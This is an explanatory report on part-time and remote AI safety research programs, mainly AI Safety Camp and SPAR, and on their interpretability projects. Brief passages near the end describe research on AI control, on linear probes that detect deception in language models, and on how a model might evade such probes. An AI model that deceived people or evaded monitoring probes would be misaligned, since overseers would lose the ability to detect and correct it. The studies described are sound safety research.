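# Mentored Alignment Programs with Interpretability Projects: AI Safety Camp, SPAR, LASR Labs and Apart Research

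## What these programs are and which of them are part-time or remote

AI Safety Camp, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), LASR Labs and Apart Research's fellowship are programs in which newcomers to AI safety spend a few months on a research project, usually advised by a more experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Alignment is the branch of AI safety concerned with making these systems pursue the goals people intend. Many of the programs' projects are in interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside the network.

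Of the four programs, only AI Safety Camp and SPAR are both part-time and remote. Apart's fellowship is remote, and its participants work at their own pace. LASR Labs participants work full-time and in person in one London office. LASR is included as an example of a program that is neither part-time nor remote. However, it also gives participants £15,000 to live on and tends to take people with more experience, so a difference in results could come from any of these factors.

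### The gap after the introductory course

Many people come into AI safety through a reading group. In 2022, 65 people signed up for one at Oxford, the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, according to *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group*, a post by the students who ran it. Someone who finishes such a course knows the main arguments but has not done any research.

In its announcement *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023), the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) wrote that university groups had widely adopted introductory reading courses but had no equally common next step for technically strong students who wanted to continue. BASIS thought that step should be research, partly because many of the best students cared more about research than about anything else a student group could offer. A project might also produce something useful,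 and it would give participants some evidence of whether they were good at research. Groups that had already tried this on a small scale had mostly run short of organisers and supervisors.

More advanced programs are harder to get into. Although LASR Labs (2024) is itself a training program and set no formal requirements for its summer round, it expected successful applicants to have some of the following: research in a relevant field, work with language models, a few years in industry with some machine learning, or a doctorate finished or under way. MATS is a fully funded 12-week fellowship in alignment, security and governance. It runs mainly in Berkeley and London, pays $6,400 a month and admits remote participants only case by case. It welcomes technical applicants with no background in machine learning if they can demonstrate strong reasoning and research potential, though a reading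 course gives them little evidence of either.

Experienced researchers' time is the scarce resource in these programs. The Oxford students also ran supervised projects, which they called "Labs", and estimated that each project took about an hour of its expert supervisor's time a week. They later added a note that they no longer endorsed everything in the post, so the figure deserves some caution. If the estimate is roughly right, a researcher with a free afternoon each week could supervise several teams.

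### What interpretability studies

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way. When the small language model GPT-2 processes the word "Paris", for example, each of its layers produces a list of 768 numbers for that word. A researcher can study a model by comparing its inputs with its outputs, or by examining its activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the most ambitious way of examining them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, if possible one as explicit as pseudocode.

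Such researchers look for features, which are pieces of what the network represents that do not break down into simpler independent pieces. "This text is in French" might be one. A neuron, meaning a single number in the list, usually does not stand for just one feature. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network gives each feature its own direction rather than its own neuron. A list of n numbers has only n neurons, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it has room for grows exponentially with n. The standard toy model compresses a long list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then tries to recover it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Features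 that share the space interfere with one another, but if each is rare they seldom occur together, and the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo this compression. It learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list, and its training penalises both errors in the rewriting and the use of too many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature then has one meaning, as with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in one of its Claude models.

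Features are what a network represents. A circuit is a set of the model's components that together carry out one identifiable task. In GPT-2, a few dozen components complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. One team in the AI Safety Hub (2023) program that later became LASR Labs studied a probe meant to detect from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

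### Why such projects suit small teams

Looking inside a model requires a copy of it, and organisations such as EleutherAI, an open research group, publish small models that anyone can download. EleutherAI also runs a program like these four, the *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026), which offers five weeks of fully online projects for people with little research experience. Its project list gives a good idea of what a beginner can attempt.

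One project there takes one or two people for at least 15 hours a week. They train several SAEs on Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, changing only the random starting point, and measure how many features the SAEs share. If every run finds a different set of features, it is hard to argue that any one set is the model's own. Two published studies reached different results, and the participants are meant to find out why. Another project takes three to six people for 10 to 20 hours a week. Some newer SAEs are supposed to recover hierarchies, with general features above specific ones, and the team builds a measure of whether those hierarchies are coherent. Part of the work uses SAEs that other researchers have already trained and released for Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about two billion parameters, so the team can skip training, the most expensive step.

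The budgets are small too. Each team at a hackathon run by Apart Research gets $400 of free computing, and AI Safety Camp budgets up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing together. MATS allows its technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. Plenty of research costs less than that, but a camp team whose idea needs computing on that scale would have to choose another. Small models also allow quick experiments, which matters when participants have ten hours a week for three months.

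Interpretability is a good subject for beginners because it is cheap and fast, but that doesn't make the findings important, and a result on a small model may not hold for a large one. The team with the truth probe wrote that other researchers should check its findings on more datasets and models. A second team in the same 2023 round studied what language models come to rely on during reinforcement learning. It used models no larger than a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and said it was unclear whether the results would generalise. Models of that size were already far behind the best ones when the teams did the work.

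### When each program began, and in what form

| Program | First ran | Hours | Place | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | April 2018 | Part-time, 10 a week | Remote (the first camp was in person) | About 3 months |
| Apart Research | Hackathons 2022, fellowship 2023 | Participants' own pace | Remote | 4 to 6 months (fellowship) |
| SPAR | Spring 2023 | Part-time, 5 to 20 a week | Remote | 3 months |
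| LASR Labs | Summer 2023, as AI Safety Hub Labs | Full-time | In person, London | 13 weeks |

AI Safety Camp is now the most thoroughly online of the four programs, but it began in person. In April 2018, after about six weeks of preparation over calls and chat, five teams spent ten days working in a hostel on Gran Canaria. Participants proposed the topics themselves, and there were no teachers. Linda Linsefors came up with the idea when she was looking for other people to do research with, and she and a co-organiser later wrote that the purpose was to build an "on-ramp" for future researchers. By its fifth edition, the camp was a four-month virtual program with six teams, including an interpretability team that tried to make neural networks more modular and so easier to understand. The 11th edition ran online from January to April 2026, and the camp expected everyone to put in 10 hours a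 week and attend a weekly meeting.

Apart Research's start date depends on whether one counts its hackathons or its fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2022)* lists two grants from the funder Open Philanthropy, totaling $130,050, for four hackathons, short events where teams build a small project. The fellowship, which is the part that resembles the other three programs, came a year later. Late in 2024 Apart added the Studio, a four-to-six-week stage between the hackathons and the fellowship in which participants turn a hackathon idea into a research proposal.

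SPAR began in Berkeley in spring 2023, with 12 researchers as mentors and 38 participants. BASIS took the name and much of the method from an earlier program at Stanford. At least three of the eleven projects BASIS listed were in interpretability. Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford then ran the program together, and SPAR opened it to students around the world. *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) announced that a new organisation called Kairos would take over from the spring 2025 round. When it took over, Kairos described the program as "virtual" and "part-time", with participants typically working 5 to 20 hours a week.

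LASR Labs has changed the most. In the summer of 2023, the program, then called AI Safety Hub Labs, lasted 12 weeks, was unpaid, and let participants choose between part-time and full-time work. The 2024 round used the new name, and everyone in it worked full-time at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety organisations share. For the round that starts in January 2027, LASR Labs also offers the £15,000, food and flights. The program probably grew out of "Labs", a scheme that Oxford students ran in 2022. They used an AI Safety Hub email address, and their scheme had the same format, with a small student team and an expert who checked in once a week.

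A remote program can still take up much of the week. EleutherAI's program is entirely online, but one of its projects, on how models represent galaxies, calls for 20 to 30 hours a week. A program can also be partly remote. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Summer research fellowship for computer science students* (2026) advertises Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS), which flies participants to the United Kingdom for a week in July to start their projects in person. They then continue remotely through September.

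### Four views of how to start

SPAR and AI Safety Camp now differ very little in hours and location, but all four programs differ on how a newcomer should get started.

AI Safety Camp is a remote program open to people from fields such as law or hardware design, and from countries far from the field's usual centres. Participants find out whether the work suits them, often on questions that few others are studying, an approach Remmelt Ellen defends in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. SPAR matches many mentors with many newcomers. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, the newcomers get guidance and experience, and the mentors get help with their own projects. At LASR Labs, teams of three or four people work full-time on a single paper, from question to submission. Apart Research runs weekend hackathons that anyone may enter, and decides who goes further based on what they produce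 there rather than their credentials.

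## AI Safety Camp, where less established researchers lead open teams

Anyone with some research experience and a workable idea can apply to lead a project at AI Safety Camp. The project lead, who may still be a doctoral student, picks a team and works alongside it for three months. The organisers chose this arrangement because few well-known researchers have time to mentor, and they think many more people could run a useful project. In a late 2023 funding appeal, AI Safety Camp told donors that it looked for thoughtful people who might become well-known researchers later, rather than competing with other programs for mentors' time.

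Linsefors argued the case at more length in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising post from early 2024. Linsefors recommends MATS to anyone who can get in. But once MATS has taken its pick, Linsefors wrote, there are still dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds who are worth mentoring. Someone who thinks programs like MATS are enough has to believe that only the top talent matters, and also that selective programs never reject anyone worth accepting. Linsefors suspected the first belief was wrong and called the second "kind of insane". Some camp participants do go on to MATS, which Linsefors took as a sign that the camp reaches people before a selective program would recognise them. (Some of them might have got in anyway.)

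Inexperienced leads may run inexperienced teams badly. Linsefors replied to this worry that leading a project is much easier than mentoring, because a lead needs one good plan and the time to carry it out, while a mentor has to give general guidance on doing research. The organisers help with the plan, and the lead has to do a share of the work. This argument is more convincing for a project with a settled method than for one whose plan fails early. At least one major funder's evaluator thought the leads had got worse.

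The part-time, remote format is meant for people who have a job or are finishing a degree. A lawyer considering a move into AI safety can try it for ten hours a week without resigning or traveling. One participant from the 2021–22 edition wrote in the same thread that MATS had been the more useful of the two programs, but guessed, without having researched it, that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much.

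### How an edition runs

The 2026 edition began with a call for project ideas. AI Safety Camp wanted leads of research projects to have some research experience, such as a year of a doctorate, an internship at a safety organisation, or past participation in a program like MATS or the camp itself. Applicants who wanted to organise tech workers needed organising experience or a solid plan to recruit teammates who had it. The idea didn't have to be original, as long as the applicant understood it and cited its source.

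Proposals were due on 28 September 2025. The camp promised everyone who met that deadline at least one call with an organiser and comments on the written plan. Applicants then had until 19 October to revise, and the organisers judged only the revised version. They asked how the project would make the world safer if it worked, whether a remote team could finish it in three months, and whether the applicant had the skills and time to complete it. They rejected any project they expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

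According to an AI Safety Camp donation page, Robert Kralisch, who handles the research projects, accepted 19 of 31 proposals. Ellen handles the projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, which doubled in number to 10. Commenting on every proposal takes a lot of staff time, and AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* calls it the biggest bottleneck in the system.

The accepted projects went online on 1 November, and people had until 23 November to apply to join a team. AI Safety Camp let them apply to particular projects or fill in one general form for all of them. The leads' requirements varied widely. A project that simulated a market in computing permits needed people comfortable with probability and Python. One on the psychological risks of chatbots was open to complete beginners. Another, on giving consumers more leverage over AI companies, excluded "rationalists,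 transhumanists, etc."

Leads had until 21 December to interview applicants and choose their teams. After an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January, the projects ran from 12 January to 19 April. Teams planned their own hours around the weekly meeting. At ten hours a week, each person would work 140 hours over the 14 weeks, or about three and a half weeks of full-time work. The camp planned to finish with online talks from 24 to 27 April. It advised people not to commit at the outset to anything beyond that date, although some teams do continue.

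### How project leads replaced mentors

AI Safety Camp's 2021 teams chose their own topics, as teams had at the first camp. Two of the six listed an outside research mentor.

Established mentors proposed AI Safety Camp's projects in 2022. Lucius Bushnaq took part that spring and later worked on interpretability at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Commenting on the camp's 2024 fundraising post, Bushnaq wrote that the newer projects, which did not have established mentors, looked no worse on average than the 2022 ones. Bushnaq had expected them to be worse, but had only glanced at them.

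AI Safety Camp adopted the lead format in 2023, when it ran fourteen teams, each under what it then called a research lead. It did this partly because sorting through team applications had taken more of the organisers' time than anything else. Reviewers also often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills, while the leads usually could. In the 2024 edition, AI Safety Camp also gave every team a coordinator.

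One of the 2023 team leads fell ill right at the start and was often unavailable afterwards because of other commitments. The team's eleven other members worked on six small projects about using language models to extend human thinking, and went "above and beyond", according to a team summary written mostly by GPT-4.

### Growth and the funding crisis

The first eight editions had 74 teams and 251 participants in total, an average of about 31 participants per edition. The ninth, in 2024, was the largest so far, with 159 participants, but had the smallest staff, two people, Linsefors and Ellen. The tenth had 32 projects and the eleventh had 27 public projects.

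The camp was close to shutting down while it grew. Some of its earlier grant money was linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and the camp froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded it back. In June 2023 it also froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder of AI safety work, but it was earmarked for participants' stipends.

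The late-2023 appeal offered donors two versions of the next edition:

| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' pay | $56,000 (two people, four months) | $126,000 (three people, six months) |
| Stipends | None | $185,000 |
| Software and other costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

In the budget version, the organisers would get the teams started and then let them work on their own. This would cost about $365 per participant at the size of the 2024 edition.

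Ellen gave several reasons why the large funders stayed away. There were fewer large funders than before. The person who had evaluated the camp for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund was not very interested in most of the new projects. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had programs for university courses and for selecting "highly talented" young people, and the camp fit neither. Ellen had also criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies, and admitted that this had not helped.

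Small donors kept the camp going. For the tenth edition, it raised $65,500 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, $7,500 from other private donors, and $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's smaller grants. Ellen then asked for $300,000 in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* and got $45,115. That was just over the $40,000 needed, along with money left over from past camps, to run 25 projects and pay Ellen and Kralisch $30,500 each. Linsefors took a break from organising. The camp also stopped offering stipends by default. When it had money, it had paid $1,500 to a lead and $1,000 to a team member.

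It is hard to say how the 2026 edition turned out. The camp published summaries of its teams' work after the 2021, 2023 and 2025 editions, but doesn't seem to have done so for 2026 by early December. The next edition, the twelfth, is also in doubt. In January 2026 Ellen was asking for at least $20,000 towards it by 6 March, and nobody had pledged anything yet, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations. AI Safety Camp put the basic cost of that edition at up to $126,000.

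There is no clear sign that a 2027 edition is running. If it had followed the previous year's timetable, its projects would have gone online around the start of November, so a January start now looks unlikely. The camp has survived worse setbacks, though, and could come back later or in a smaller form. When Ellen and Kralisch were raising money for 2026, their fallback plan was to support about ten projects without running a full program.

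### Modularity: can a network be split into parts?

Before sparse autoencoders were common, the camp's early interpretability teams tried other ways of breaking a network into pieces, such as looking for modularity. A network is modular if its neurons fall into groups that interact a lot internally and little with one another. If such groups exist and each has its own function, a researcher can study them one at a time, with fewer interactions to consider. For example, a thousand neurons have 499,500 possible pairs, but if they split cleanly into ten groups of a hundred, only 49,500 of those pairs lie within a group.

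The 2021 modularity team, Logan Smith and four others, looked for such groups with spectral clustering. This method treats neurons as points in a network of similarities and divides the network into groups with little similarity between them. The result depends on what counts as similar, so the team tried three measures. The first compared how the neurons respond to small changes, using derivatives. The second was how often two neurons are active together, and the third was how much one neuron's activation reveals about the other's.

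Neurons can divide cleanly into clusters that are still hard to understand, so the team tried to test whether its clusters were easier to interpret than the same number of neurons chosen without regard to clusters. It ran out of time before finishing the test.

A 2022 team returned to modularity and had much more success finding support. The Long-Term Future Fund gave the project $125,000 after the camp, and Bushnaq, who worked on it, recalled further grants. He wrote in early 2024 that the research was "basically still continuing" at Apollo. The lasting result was therefore a line of research rather than a finding from the three months of the camp. Established mentors proposed the projects that year, so this result is weaker evidence for the present format.

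### Looking inside a game-playing agent

Another 2021 team, which included Lee Sharkey and Daniel Braun, studied agents that learn to play a video game by trial and error. Researchers already had a technique for image classifiers called feature visualisation. They adjust an image step by step until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, then inspect the result. The adjustments rely on derivatives of the neuron's activation with respect to the image.

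The chain of derivatives breaks with a game-playing agent because the agent's input at each moment depends on its earlier actions through the game's code, which usually isn't differentiable. The team therefore trained a neural network to imitate the game and connected it to the agent. This let them search for a whole stretch of play that activated a given neuron at a given moment.

The method worked in CoinRun, a simple platform game, though the generated pictures were still too coarse. Single neurons in the agent's hidden state encoded different features in different contexts, so the team began to look at directions in the activations instead, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders.

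### Transformers that solve mazes

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Michael Ivanitskiy, Alex Spies and their colleagues asked whether a model that learns to solve mazes builds an internal map of the maze. They studied small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model but were mostly grid positions here. The researchers thank AI Safety Camp for supporting the project at first and for bringing many of them together.

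The model received each maze as text that listed, in random order, which neighbouring positions were connected, then gave the start and the target. It had to write the shortest path, one position at a time. Nothing in the setup indicated that the position (1,3) is next to (1,4).

The paper concentrates on two models. The smaller one, with about 1.2 million parameters, trained only on mazes without forks. The larger one, with about 9.6 million, trained on mazes where it had to choose between branches. On new six-by-six mazes with forks, they did as follows:

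| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Path exactly correct | 24.2% | 82.4% |
| Path never crosses a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% |
| Path ends at the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |

Both models almost always reached the target (bottom row), but the smaller one usually went through a wall to get there. The larger model also generalized less well than these results suggest. On seven-by-seven mazes with forks, fewer than 30% of its paths were exactly correct. Its training mazes had been dense only within six-by-six areas.

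The researchers looked for a map using linear probes on a single token, the marker that opens the path. At that point the model has read the whole maze but has not written any of the solution. They trained a separate probe for each side of every position in the grid. Each probe predicts a wall when R · p exceeds 0.5, where R is the list of activations at that token and p is the probe's learned list of weights.

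In the larger model, the probes were over 90% accurate on average after the second layer, and the researchers could redraw mazes from that one token with few mistakes. The average slightly overstates how well the probes work, because the outer walls are always there and a probe can get them right by always answering "wall". Accuracy fell in later layers.

The team also found what it called adjacency heads. An attention head is a component that lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one. One head in the smaller model consistently attended to positions that were one step away and not blocked by a wall. But the probes could not read a clear map from the smaller model. The map and the adjacency head therefore came from different models, and the paper does not combine them into one account of how a transformer solves a maze.

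It also did not show that the larger model *uses* its map. The map became clearer during training at about the time the model got better at mazes, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues called "suggestive but incomplete evidence". Some of the other models they trained did well with no readable map, though the very best did have one. They left the decisive test, altering the activations, for later.

The follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), used the same maze software on grids of up to seven by seven. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), it used sparse autoencoders and found that the models' internal maps play a causal role. It also found that the models could handle more active features at once than occurred in training. This supports the guess in the first paper, at least for small transformers and small mazes. The 2026 paper also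 describes the software as the shared basis of this line of work. It credits the readable maps and the adjacency heads to a 2024 paper by Nolte and colleagues, although Ivanitskiy and colleagues had reported both in 2023.

Ellen also lists *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning* (2024) among the camp's papers. It focuses more on changing a model's internals than on explaining them. The method removes information about harmful material from the model's internal layers, so that someone who later trains the model for harmful purposes has less of that information to use.

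### Does a small language model plan ahead?

By 2025 sparse autoencoders were a standard tool, and Google had released a full set for its Gemma-2 models. A seven-person team used them for two studies. In the more complete one, the team investigated whether a language model chooses a later word in advance and writes towards it, or picks each token as it comes.

Researchers at Anthropic had already found planning in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line ended in "habit" instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) extended this work from one poem to a test for planning that works on any prompt.

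The test looks for an SAE feature that meets two conditions involving a token that appears later in the model's answer. First, the later token must be among those the feature most promotes when researchers translate the feature directly into the model's vocabulary. Second, the feature must affect the text leading up to that token. When researchers subtract the feature from the activations at an earlier position and let the model write on, the next token must change, something between it and the later token must change, and the later token must disappear. A feature that promotes the later token but only matters just before that token appears counts as improvisation.

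Testing every feature at every token is impractical. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a 100-token prompt would require roughly 42 million tests (the paper's figure of 4.2 million looks like a slip). The team therefore first found the 20,000 to 30,000 features that mattered most for the next token, then grouped those that pointed to the same later token and tested each group together.

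One programming task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the code has to refer to element 1. When the model was about to write the comma after the list's name, a feature for "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so "1" never appeared and the code failed. The model therefore wrote the comma because it was going to need the "1" several tokens later.

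Gemma behaved differently from Claude on the couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no feature passed both tests. The features for "habit" began to matter only at the last word.

The team used 60 basic programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma had solved for the larger experiment. (Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.) The test found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36. The team then gave the 24 tasks with clear results to the base model, which lacks that extra training. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

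Those are small numbers, but the pattern is probably not luck. If the base model's six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have landed in the planning group only about 1.3% of the time. The meaning of the gap is less clear, because the planning tasks may simply be harder. The comparison also favours the tuned model, since the team kept only tasks that model solved.

The best evidence on this comes from individual failures. In one task, the base model had features for the right token and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the team suppressed the minus sign, it produced the right formula. Nainani and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves existing planning rather than creating it. The cases they describe fit that conclusion, but they describe only two in detail.

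The larger weakness is that results on 36 tasks were inconclusive. Sometimes the later token was already in the prompt, so a feature for it might have reflected the prompt rather than a plan. Sometimes suppressing a feature made the model write nonsense, which could mean that the suppression had removed a plan or that it had disrupted the model more generally. The SAEs were also trained on the base model, although the team used them on the tuned model as well. The test is still a meaningful advance over studying a single poem, and other researchers can run it because the code is public.

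The paper cites a five-author study for the SAE method itself. Two of the five had been on AI Safety Camp teams in 2021, Logan Smith on the modularity team and Lee Sharkey on the team that studied game-playing agents.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The same team's other study was about SAE errors. An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations perfectly. If x is the original list of numbers and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, the error is x − x̂. Researchers would like to treat this error as noise, but if it contains information the model uses, an explanation built only from SAE features is incomplete.

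The team tested this on grammar, using sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "the keys that the man holds are". In its summary of the 2025 projects, AI Safety Camp reports that removing the errors completely destroyed the model's performance on the task. But restoring a narrow group of SAE features in the model's later-middle layers undid all the damage. One possible explanation is that the errors carry half-finished features spread across several layers, so an SAE trained on a single layer can't capture them.

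To check, the team tried to train a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but covers several layers at once. They got stuck at the training stage and proposed an experiment for someone else to run. They also used linear probes to test whether the errors contain combinations of simpler features, such as "A and B" or "A but not B", but the results were inconclusive. The restoration result is still interesting because it means the errors matter in a more specific way than they would if the SAE were just not good enough yet.

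### Punctuation, deception and differential equations

Another 2025 team found that some language models rely surprisingly heavily on punctuation. The team intervened on the activations at punctuation tokens and observed how the output changed. GPT-2 depended on these tokens heavily in several layers, a DeepSeek model in only one layer, and Gemma not at all. Studying only GPT-2 might have wrongly suggested that language models in general depend on punctuation. The team submitted its paper to AAAI, a large AI conference.

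A four-person team wanted to work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Because that research needs a lot of software, the team started with a smaller project, testing whether linear probes can detect deception. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the text and judge whether it is deceptive. The probes did about as well as the judge, and Apollo Research reached a similar result at around the same time. This is useful because a probe takes almost no compute to run once the model has computed its activations. The team sent a paper to a workshop after about a month and a half, then spent the remaining time on further experiments, such as comparing types of probe.

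Valentin Slepukhin led the largest team, in which 23 people studied transformers that work with series of numbers instead of language. Some of these models predict the next number, and others infer the differential equation behind the series, a rule for how fast something changes. Because the right answer is known exactly, the team could check a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour more easily than with language.

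The team built several tools and saw a pattern in one model that resembled the textbook formula for estimating a rate of change, (x(t + h) − x(t)) / h, where h is a short step in time. It called this result preliminary and planned to keep working on it. If everyone put in ten hours a week, this larger team had over 3,000 hours, more than three times as many as the seven people who produced the planning paper and the study of SAE errors, yet its result was still unfinished.

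Other work from that year was just as tentative. One team compared recordings of human brain activity with GPT-2's activations during language tasks and found small correlations, which it said needed more experiments to confirm. One participant in a ten-person team, whose members mostly worked separately, made artificial data with known features to find out when SAEs recover them.

AI Safety Camp's 2026 projects included several more on these questions. One was to study why probes fail on new data or when a model tries to evade them, which is a natural next problem after the deception work. Another was to detect from a model's internals whether it is reasoning about the next few minutes or the next few years. A third was to have AI agents look for recurring circuits in thousands of attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a single prompt.

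## SPAR, where many mentors each choose their own participants

AI Safety Camp works around the shortage of well-known researchers with time to mentor, while SPAR tries to give those researchers a reason to make time. A SPAR mentor brings a piece of their own research, chooses who will work on it, and gets several people's help for three months. When SPAR opened its spring 2025 round, it said the value it adds is that mentors produce more research than they could alone and newcomers find out whether the work suits them.

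If both sides gain, the program can grow as fast as researchers offer to mentor, without hiring them. SPAR said in an older guide for mentors that it paid neither mentors nor participants. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* still listed mentoring for SPAR as volunteer work in summer 2026.

The weak point is the time supervision takes. Suppose a mentor spends five hours a week on a team of four people who each work ten, for a total of 40. The mentor gains time only if an hour of a newcomer's work is worth more than an eighth of an hour of the mentor's. That is easy when the team is running the same experiment on ten models, but much harder when it has to work out which experiment to run, because a newcomer's mistake can take up more of the mentor's time than the help saves.

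Some mentors seem to think the exchange is worth it. Georg Lange, an independent researcher, proposed a project for spring 2026 that continued an earlier SPAR project, and SPAR reports that many mentors invite participants back or hire them. Mentors who regretted taking part would be less visible, since they would not propose another project.

A mentor who wants help has a reason to pick applicants who already have the right skills, but SPAR exists partly for people who are still acquiring them. SPAR's *Advice for applying* warns that mentors often want very specific expertise and that brilliant people miss out for lack of it. Participants also work on someone else's research question. This protects them from choosing a hopeless one, but gives them less practice at choosing than an AI Safety Camp lead gets before anyone joins the team.

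### From student groups to Kairos

After the first round at Berkeley, student groups at Georgia Tech and Stanford joined in running SPAR. In *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*, Sett reported 18 projects in the first wave of an autumn round, probably in 2023. Most were in alignment, and the organisers wanted more in governance and engineering. They were looking for senior graduate students, faculty and professionals to advise undergraduates and junior graduate students.

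The organisers recruited in two waves because Berkeley and Georgia Tech run on semesters, while Stanford runs on quarters. According to SPAR's early web page, the waves were a way to coordinate, and advisors could still propose projects and students could still apply at almost any point. Projects lasted at least three months, and teams could choose to continue for longer.

Kairos, a nonprofit, took over SPAR in late 2024, when the program was on its fifth round. It also took over a program that pairs organisers of university AI safety groups with mentors. In its profile on the job site Idealist, Kairos later described its strategy as backing programs that can grow with public interest, so that the field can absorb many new people quickly. SPAR fits that strategy well because it needs no office or teaching staff.

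SPAR's basic format has changed little since the student groups ran it, but it now accepts mid-career professionals as well as undergraduates. It doesn't require research experience, and many participants have had none.

### How a round runs

The spring 2026 round took just over six months from the first call for mentors to the last day of research. Mentors proposed projects between 5 November and 5 December, and SPAR gave its decisions on 15 December. SPAR wanted projects that a team could finish in three months, with a clear account of how they would reduce catastrophic risks. It usually turned down laboratory work because everyone takes part remotely.

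Participant applications opened two days later and closed on 14 January. Applicants filled in a general form and then answered separate questions for each project they wanted to join. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), a successful applicant to the previous round, reported spending eight hours on the written part and one hour on interviews. SPAR did not ask for references.

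A project's application questions can amount to a small research exercise. SPAR advises applicants who propose an experiment to explain why they would run it, what data they expect and how they would interpret the results. It also suggests preparing by taking ARENA, a course in practical alignment research skills, or by reproducing a published paper.

Demand varies widely by project, from five applications to 249 in fall 2025. SPAR puts a badge on projects with fewer applications, but warns that the badge attracts applicants and the places can fill quickly. Each mentor judges applications separately, so someone turned down for one project can still get into another. People who applied to more projects were more likely to get a place.

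SPAR mentors choose their own participants. According to the older guide, they see their applicants in a shared table and can start interviewing before the deadline. They can also turn everyone down and cancel the project. Like AI Safety Camp's leads, mentors are probably better placed than the organisers to judge who suits their project. But reading 249 applications at five minutes each would take almost 21 hours, though SPAR offers to help with screening.

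Applicants heard back between 2 and 6 February, and the teams worked from 16 February to 16 May. In its older guide, SPAR asked mentors to meet the whole team every week and each participant every week or two. Participants also write regular reports for SPAR, so the organisers can notice a stalled project without supervising the research themselves.

Two people who have completed SPAR may have done very different amounts of research, because participants can choose to work anywhere from 5 to 20 hours a week for 13 weeks. The total is 65 hours at the low end, which is less than two full-time weeks, and 260 hours at the high end, nearly twice what AI Safety Camp expects of its participants.

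Teams can apply for up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing and paid access to models, thirty times what AI Safety Camp budgets for a project. With that much money, an interpretability team can repeat a finding from a small model on a larger one.

The round leads up to a public demo day. For fall 2025, SPAR held it on 13 December in Gather.town, an online space where visitors move between posters as avatars. The day began with an hour and a half of posters, followed by an hour of short talks, then a career fair that opened to SPAR participants half an hour before the public. The round ended on 20 December, so teams had another week to work after presenting. After that, a team could stop or continue with its mentor.

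### Three times as many projects in a year

| Round | Research period | Projects offered |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 10 February to 17 May | 46 |
| Fall 2025 | 15 September to 20 December | 80 |
| Spring 2026 | 16 February to 16 May | 137 |

SPAR expected to accept over 200 people in fall 2025 and ended up with 309, in 55 countries. The difference makes sense when mentors decide how many people to take. There were just under four participants per project on average. At the same rate, the spring 2026 round would have had about 530 participants if every project on offer went ahead.

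Some of the 137 projects may not have gone ahead, because mentors aren't committed to a project until they accept a participant. There are also fewer mentors than projects, because SPAR lets mentors run as many as they have time for. Charles Martinet, who works on AI governance, offered six, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered four.

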